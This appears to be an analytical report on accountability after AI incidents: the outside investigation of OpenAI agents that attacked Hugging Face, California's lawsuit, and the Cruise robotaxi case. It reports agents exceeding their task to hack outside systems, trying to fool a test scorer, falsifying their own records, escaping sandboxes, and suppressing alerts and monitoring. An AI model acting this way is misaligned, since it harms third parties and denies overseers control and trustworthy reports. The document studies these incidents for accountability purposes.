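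The protection has limits. The authors decide what counts as important to the conclusions about the seven questions. One cut they mention removed some of the context on how OpenAI trained and used the research model. That context may matter little for working out what the agents did on 11 July, but it may matter a good deal for judging whether OpenAI should have seen it coming. The statement also covers only deletions, and the authors made corrections and changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback on the drafts.

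OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the public could read. Models like these write out their thinking as they work, and this "chain of thought" is the best evidence of why an agent did something. The private version of the report sent to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the authors had to paraphrase the rest. They mark each paraphrase and also mark the parts they weren't sure they had understood, but readers can't check the paraphrases against the original text.

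In a footnote, the authors disclose that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. Financial auditors under similar pressure don't usually disclose it. The authors don't say which judgment calls were affected. The most likely effect is on the wording and on which of OpenAI's cuts they contested, rather than on the number of agents or the order of events.

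### How the evidence grew

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They later received about 200 more transcripts and the full contents of the board, but the board data arrived late on the final day. It had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up to share. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators said they could not reach confident conclusions.

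OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. This time they checked whether their transcripts were complete by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced 25% of them. Roughly 70% of the attackers' activity had been missing from the transcripts the investigators were studying.

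For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators took a new sample of 100 messages, found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and identified a likely author for six more. They estimate that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

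The extra days changed what the investigators found. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On that visit, they learned it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. All the false entries they found were small and obvious tests, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones.

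OpenAI deserves credit for not publishing after two days, when it could still have called the work independent. On 3 August it turned down a broader request for data, saying the data would take substantial additional time to assemble, but twelve days later it supplied most of what the investigators wanted. An investigator with legal powers would not have had to wait for the company to change its mind.

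A smaller problem was that the investigators did much of the writing away from OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer consult the transcripts. In several footnotes, they acknowledge that they couldn't confirm a detail, such as whether an agent that had agreed to a risky experiment carried it out.

### An investigator that was also a suspect

Nobody could have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript were only that long, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

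The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that made up about 5% of the attackers. It searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, labelled messages and wrote well over a thousand pages of notes. The investigators checked samples by hand but say they often had to defer to it. They list three worries. First, Sol made mistakes, some of which they didn't notice for a while. Once it overlooked a large part of the data behind a chart. Second, it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Third, Sol might have lied. The investigators noticed no case of this, but they doubt they would have caught one.

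These doubts affect some findings less than others. The number of messages comes directly from the board, and the order of events fits the accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI. The quotations are also strong evidence because readers can see the agents' own words, although Sol selected many of them. One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many others recognised that they were out of bounds and carried on. One concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

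The weakest findings are about what agents did not do, because they depend on how much the search caught. Sol's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did, and little sign of agents trying to deceive people. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified records completely, and the investigators discovered them later by following up some of that search's results.

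Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. They base this partly on a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Sol classified about 60% of them as chiefly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as chiefly seeking solutions or other agents' records. But it also labeled 97 of the 100 as having some interest in the scorer and 89 as having some interest in solutions or records, so most showed interest in both. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully.

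### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI describes the motive differently. It says the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions online, and Hugging Face was a place where they might find them. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to tamper with the marking.

The two reports are also hard to reconcile on the falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different sets of logs, though neither report settles the point. OpenAI had read several drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

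At 37 pages against 91, as Fortune notes, OpenAI's report is the shorter one, but it covers much of what the other had to leave out. Its timeline starts in April, and it records a series of warnings:

- On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the storage system asking other agents for a missing file.
- Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
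- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the storage system as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the storage system out. The next day staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it.
- OpenAI rebuilt the system, added restrictions and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board running the next day.

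OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Two of them, the alarm of 27 June and the outage of 4 July, fall within the dates OpenAI gave the outside investigators. The investigators mention the outage and the pause in testing, but the seven questions narrowed the inquiry more than the dates did, because they gave the investigators no reason to ask who had decided what.

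OpenAI's report also describes a search of old training records for causes. The company found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during training that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. It also measured the effect of the impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

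OpenAI has promised tighter isolation of test systems, automatic monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests, more training against this kind of behaviour, and clearer rules about who can stop an experiment. It says the new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI ran the test itself, after the event, knowing what to look for, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check the claim.

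OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to assist its lawyers, which may let it claim legal privilege over that work. OpenAI's own report gives little raw evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that it has almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and a court might still find OpenAI's report the more useful of the two documents because it is the company's own account of the warnings it received.

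### Invited guests or crash investigators

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August asking about the incidents and requesting the logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring him to its conference presentation, blog post and technical reports, and to the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI did not provide the logs, and Casar called the response "insufficient". In Bovens's terms, a forum had questioned the company and been referred to, among other things, a report that outsiders had written to answer different questions.

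Some readers thought the investigators should never have had to accept such terms. Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, one reader praised the investigators for doing what they could and blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. The commenter argued that if companies won't grant this voluntarily, the law should require it for incidents above a certain severity.

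MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition letter called for a federal investigation with support from independent auditors. Common Dreams quotes an article by Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who answer two common industry objections by arguing that the law can protect confidential information and that the government can assign the work to a single agency so that companies don't face several investigations at once. They add that AI agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have hacked third parties in separate incidents.

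METR also wants much more than it got in July. It proposes that AI companies keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In a May report, METR had already counted 44 such incidents, including some in which agents escaped from test environments, invented results or hid what they had done. METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigations or at least review them closely. Each investigation should establish what happened, trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the company's fixes would deal with the cause.

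Set beside that proposal, the OpenAI investigation looks like a first instalment.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and recreating the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis; no use of the research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the board activity from 7 to 13 July |
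| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, plus time to write |

METR accepts that a narrow first inquiry is useful because it gives the public basic facts while a longer one continues. It calls the exercise "an excellent precedent", and its argument for working by invitation rests partly on timing. Wijk and colleagues were in the building while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and they read the agents' unedited reasoning, which AI companies guard closely. An agency that had to argue with a company's lawyers over each demand might have waited months for the same files, and might have had no one who could interpret them.

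The precedent depends on companies wanting to follow it, though. OpenAI invited outsiders after Hugging Face had gone public and, as The Decoder notes, had contacted the FBI. By then, OpenAI had a lot to gain from a credible account. A company whose agents did something similar unnoticed by outsiders would have far less reason to invite METR, and unless a law required it to report the incident, nobody would know to ask about it. Even investigators who are let in have to think about whether they will be welcome next time, as the footnote about judgment calls indicates.

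Agreeing on the terms of an investigation before anything goes wrong would reduce that pressure. A developer could commit to an investigation that covers the period since the first known warning, includes questions about its own staff, and lets investigators publish their findings on both. It would then have less room to bargain when it has the most to hide. Companies may resist making this commitment, but their customers would also learn something from a public refusal.

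Since August, METR and Redwood have examined one subject that the first inquiry excluded, the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its internal agents. METR announced on 22 October that an employee from each group had spent three weeks stress-testing the system and had found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has kept the investigation of the other main omission, its staff's handling of the early warnings, in-house. The company's August report said that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents was still under way.

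## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing the company of endangering the public and misleading people about how safely it tests its models. No court has ruled on the allegations. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which had published a long account of its mistakes and told the state about other incidents. The case therefore bears on whether companies end up worse off for reporting their own failures.

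### Fifteen states and a subpoena

Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, 13 days after the company publicly disclosed the attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told OpenAI to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe.

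The demand for records was the most useful for any later case. A company that expects a lawsuit must not destroy evidence, and a judge can punish it if it does. AI developers produce enormous logs and have ordinary reasons to delete old ones, so a letter in early August could determine whether records from May survive for a court to see.

The officials then knew little beyond what the two companies had published. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the officials quoted Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions" and concluded that the agents were trying to steal an answer key. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents had focused more on learning how to fool the scorer.

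On 20 August, Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena, a binding demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. OpenAI had until 14 September to name every employee involved in the attack or the test behind it, hand over everything about how it discovered the attack, and describe its safety measures. Alabama also asked about every other case in which an OpenAI model had broken into a computer system. For any document it withheld as privileged, OpenAI had to give the date, author, recipients and reason for the claim. This requirement matters because OpenAI had brought in a security firm to assist its lawyers.

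Footnotes in two of the requests cite OpenAI's blog post about the attack. A third request uses a Reuters report that a model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls. Alabama's lawyers had read the public accounts and asked for the underlying files.

The most troubling request, number eight, asks for the name of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. These people would make the best witnesses, as the emails from Meta's safety staff showed in New Mexico. But an employee thinking of writing a warning now has to consider that a prosecutor may receive their name. The whistleblower protection that the 15 states demand would partly address this worry, but it can't stop colleagues from resenting someone whose email ends up in court.

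The Next Web also noticed that none of the requests mentions Alabama's consumers, although the state relied on its consumer protection law. OpenAI could use this to argue that the subpoena went too far.

### What California already had

California didn't sign the August letter, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had a binding safety agreement with OpenAI. In 2025 he had approved the restructuring that turned OpenAI's business arm into a more conventional company. In return, OpenAI made security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

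The agreement did not prevent the attack. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a committee that concentrated on launches might not have looked closely at the test. Bonta's lawsuit relies on general laws that apply to any business in the state and does not include a claim for breach of the agreement.

He opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena the same month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationally, was also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month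 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Such federal inquiries can take years (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

### The two claims

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state has to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to find a customer who believed it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

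The second claim is public nuisance, which New Mexico also used against Meta. In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that any value unsafe tests have to society is too small to justify the danger to firms, public bodies and people who go online.

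California has used nuisance law against dangerous products before. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was harmful. Knowledge is likely to matter here too, and Bonta accuses OpenAI in his opening paragraph of "knowingly" developing its models without adequate safeguards. But lead paint was in a very large number of houses, while Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached only five of its customers' datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and that other customer-facing services were unaffected. The nuisance claim will therefore depend heavily on the other incidents and on possible future harm.

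Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, so it is hard to apply when software breaks in against its owner's wishes.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger, return money it obtained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. These are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be

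80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would barely notice. A court might instead count misleading messages to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The result here could be anywhere between those two sums, or nothing.

Court-ordered changes would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants to force the company to monitor its models and secure its test environments. A judge would have to turn those demands into instructions that someone can check. A New Mexico judge refused to appoint a monitor for Meta because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure.

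In one episode in the California case, an agent allegedly escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A court could order OpenAI to make training runs stop automatically when its systems detect an escape.

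### Where the evidence comes from

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they have grounds to think something is true but did not witness it. Those grounds vary considerably between allegations.

| Allegation | Evidence already available | What the state still has to show |
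|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's August report, Hugging Face's technical reconstruction, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation | Very little, since OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI tested dangerous models without their usual safeguards | OpenAI's public statements | That doing so was unreasonable |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warnings | The timeline in OpenAI's August report | Who saw them and what they understood |
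| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's own statement to Bonta's office, plus outside reports of some incidents | When they happened and how serious they were |
| OpenAI broke its own policies and put growth ahead of safety | Little that is public | Almost everything, probably from internal documents |

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed most of the information in the first three rows. The outside reports confirm the attack and add detail. IBTimes UK, for instance, puts the number of agents in the state's case at about 700, the figure that Wijk and colleagues had published. The 80 incidents are the most important new fact from the state's own inquiry. The last row is the weakest. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear that AI could cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but a court can learn little from this forecast about the technology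 about how OpenAI makes decisions.

### Foreseeable and misleading

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively, but still removed their protections during tests. He says the company then overlooked signs, weeks before the attack, that agents were escaping.

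The last step is the strongest, because OpenAI's August report gives dates for the warnings its staff received in May and June, including the alarm that the on-call team didn't consider a reason to stop the run. OpenAI responds that these signals look clearer in hindsight. The state writes that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. Which verb applies could matter a lot, because a manager who ignored a warning knew of the risk, while one who missed it may have been careless.

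OpenAI can also argue that nothing like this had happened before. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But an unprecedented event can still be predictable. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into software, and had cut them off from the internet because it understood that they might try to break into something else.

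The complaint is imprecise about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The state writes that OpenAI says it learned of this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but in OpenAI's timeline, an alarm on its own systems led staff to the agents. Either way, OpenAI took a week after the last break-in to work out that its own agents were responsible.

To support its claim that OpenAI made misleading statements, the state compares the company's public promises with its conduct. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta says this wasn't true and cites the company's later publications as evidence. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they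 become more capable, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

These disclosures came after the attack, so they can't show by themselves that an earlier promise was false when OpenAI made it. The warnings from May and June are better evidence, especially if OpenAI repeated its assurances after staff had seen them. A court will want the exact words and dates of those assurances. A promise to "invest in" secure testing is much harder to prove false than a claim that no agent can escape.

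### The 80 incidents

The state cites OpenAI's losses of control over its agents as evidence that the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI admits that it "lost control" of agents over 80 times during testing. Bonta's public statement called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean 80 hacks. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure doesn't represent 80 successful attacks, and some cases may involve an agent that got onto the internet and did little else.

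Other cases were clearly serious. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In one incident, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and California says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

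The dates of the incidents matter more than their number for the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Incidents that staff knew about before July show that staff had reason to expect trouble, while those OpenAI found later by searching old logs show that the danger existed but not that anyone had noticed it. Incidents since August bear on whether the repairs worked.

The number also supports the state's complaint about secrecy. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit, so it had told the state's investigators about more than 50 that it had not made public. Some may have been too minor to publish, but OpenAI chose which ones to describe, and readers of its reports could not tell how many were missing.

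### Blog posts in reply to a subpoena

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state wanted details of every incident the company knew about, but Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Myrow that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

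If the state's description is right, OpenAI responded to a legal demand much as it had to Congressman Casar's letter, by pointing to what it had already published. Published reports are a poor substitute for internal records because the company chooses what goes in them. They may be accurate and still leave out an email that explains why nobody stopped the run.

California can ask a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena, but suing gives it wider powers to obtain evidence through discovery. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed by Myrow, thinks a "fuller accounting" could be one of the lawsuit's two main benefits, along with an order to improve safeguards. A settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence private. Six days after filing, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against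 OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI says it has been open, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a company statement that lists its technical report, a "separate independent report", notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. These steps may persuade a judge that OpenAI acted responsibly after July, but they are weaker evidence of its conduct before then. The independent report is also a limited defence because its agreed questions did not cover what OpenAI's employees knew.

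The company also complains that the state is singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. Other labs have had trouble too. Meta said in August that one of its models had gone onto the internet and hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups filed a case under the same competition law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite an Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder, and another incident in which Claude got past a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts.

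However, a company isn't excused just because a problem is common. In a 1932 case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tugs had no radio either, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes testimony that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If so, OpenAI may have followed industry practice and still failed to take reasonable care. Widespread incidents also make the next one easier to foresee.

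The argument that the lawsuit is unfair is stronger as a criticism of policy. California sued the company whose accident became famous and which then published the most about it, while a company that had the same problem but told nobody would not be in court.

### Does disclosure discourage disclosure?

Prosecutors have used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Alabama based requests on its blog post, and California relies on the company's timeline, research and count of incidents. A cautious lawyer at another AI company would probably advise it to publish less, and above all to cut admissions like OpenAI's that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

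Events since August don't show a simple chilling effect, though. OpenAI published its most damaging report three weeks after the 15 states wrote to it and six days after Alabama issued its subpoena, and it kept disclosing incidents during California's investigation. It may have concluded that silence would look worse, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public and could publish its own evidence. It is not yet clear how frank AI companies will be now that a state has sued, particularly about incidents that no outsider has noticed.

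In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California now cites the breach to dispute OpenAI's claim that nothing else was as severe as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may well be right about the harm done, but the delay gave both governments a grievance that prompt notice would have reduced.

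The reason for the delay also matters. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June and waited to report it, it concealed the breach. If it found the breach only when it reviewed old logs after July, it could not have reported it sooner, but it had failed to notice its own agent entering a foreign government's system. California accuses OpenAI of that kind of poor monitoring.

A law requiring companies to report incidents would remove part of the dilemma. Failing to report would be an offence, so a company could no longer gain by hiding what its rivals disclose, and OpenAI would have less reason to say it was being singled out. California's frontier AI law already requires reports of certain critical safety incidents. The EU's duty to report serious AI incidents does not apply until August 2027, according to The Next Web.

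Lawmakers would still have to define an incident. OpenAI had published 27 cases but gave the state a total of more than 80, so the count can depend heavily on the definition. They would also have to decide whether courts could use the reports. American law already protects some kinds of safety work. In a lawsuit for damages after a plane crash, neither side can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, though they can use facts its investigators collected. In California, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's later repairs to prove it was negligent. A similar rule for AI incidents could protect a company's analysis of its mistakes and leave its logs and emails open to the other side. The people harmed would lose some useful evidence, including the company's own opinion of what it did wrong.

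A company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If the reporting deadline runs from the moment of discovery, a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that catches an escape within minutes. A reporting duty would therefore need minimum standards for monitoring and keeping logs, and penalties for failing to notice what a competent company would have seen.

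## Cruise: a company-commissioned report and the vehicle regulators

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies that run driverless cars to report crashes in writing. The rule covers any crash that causes injury or damage if an automated driving system was on within the previous 30 seconds. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), broke this rule in October 2023. One of its cars had dragged an injured woman along the street, and the company left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA, although more than 100 employees had heard about it by the next morning.

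Cruise then paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct. In January 2024, Cruise published the findings with a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent, and it also filed them with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the report and its annex.

### The crash and the software

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal paused in front of a Nissan. The driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking and later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with no one inside. The Cruise car began braking only a quarter of a second before it reached her and hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped, then moved off again within a tenth of a second and dragged her about 20 feet.

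Exponent's analysis, dated 12 December 2023, treats the collision and the dragging as separate problems. It attributes the collision to the Nissan. To avoid the woman, the Cruise car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had only just landed in its lane. A human driver who saw the Nissan hit her would have had 2.9 seconds to react and stop, but by Exponent's figures would have needed at least 3.1. Exponent didn't calculate how much an earlier reaction would have reduced the severity of the impact. It listed as a contributing factor that the software never allowed for the woman ending up in the car's lane, although it had been tracking both her and the Nissan.

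The car dragged the woman because its software misclassified the collision. After a collision, Cruise's cars could either make an emergency stop or perform a milder manoeuvre, pulling over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic. The software chose between them based on where the struck object had been just before the impact. The woman was lying on the road, and the car's lidar (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, and the car pulled over.

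The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but an error in its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off to find a better place to stop. It stopped automatically only when its wheel sensors showed the left rear wheel turning out of step with the others. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

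Exponent inspected the car and met Cruise's engineers, but it relied on data Cruise supplied and couldn't guarantee the data were complete. Cruise also blacked out much of the technical detail as confidential business information, so readers can follow the explanation but can't test it.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan, and Cruise's executives spent most of the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, a safety engineer, messaged colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. Managers discussed this at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, and by 6:28 the staff had a 45-second video that showed it. But the press team kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting her.

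Cruise briefed officials throughout the day on 3 October. Its plan was to play the video and answer questions, without mentioning the dragging first.

| Who | What happened on 3 October | When they got the video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The connection kept failing, and Wood stopped the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, 11:30 a.m. | Most Cruise staff remember playing the full video; the DMV says the footage ended before the car moved again | 13 October |
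| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, by phone around 12:30 p.m. | Cruise says it offered to show the video; the CPUC's analyst denies it | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, 3:30 p.m. | The video played properly, up to six times | At the meeting |

The city officials noticed the dragging at once. One asked, "this car moves with the woman underneath it, is that what we are seeing?" Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting had never watched the full video before and were also shocked. The footage was clear to people who could see it, which makes Cruise's silence in the earlier meetings harder to excuse. According to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting, Alicia Fenrick, a senior company lawyer, considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Staff had prepared an answer about it, but nobody from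 NHTSA asked.

NHTSA's rules require crash reports to describe events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, which was due within a day. He sent the draft to Fenrick and another lawyer, who had both been in the NHTSA meeting, but nobody suggested adding the dragging. Ten days after the crash he filed an update saying there was nothing new. Cruise didn't describe the dragging until its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so and a month after NHTSA got the video.

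In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. More time could help a company establish the facts, but Cruise already had them before it filed.

### What the law firm found

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the DMV suspended its driverless permit. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, collected more than 205,000 documents and reported on 24 January 2024. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. No one had taken charge of deciding what to tell regulators. Some senior people, including the chief legal officer by his own account, went into briefings without knowing that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

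Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It reasoned that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA the same day and played it repeatedly for the city. This is a strong argument against an organised plan to conceal the dragging, but a weaker one about individuals. Employees told the firm that a colleague had come out of the DMV meeting relieved, saying something like "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel answered that this relief did not prove the colleague had intended to mislead the DMV.

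Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, so its account of the disputed DMV meeting relies mainly on Cruise employees, whose company was in trouble over the meeting. One Cruise employee who attended supported the DMV's account. Cruise's security staff checked Wood's computer but could not establish which video he had played.

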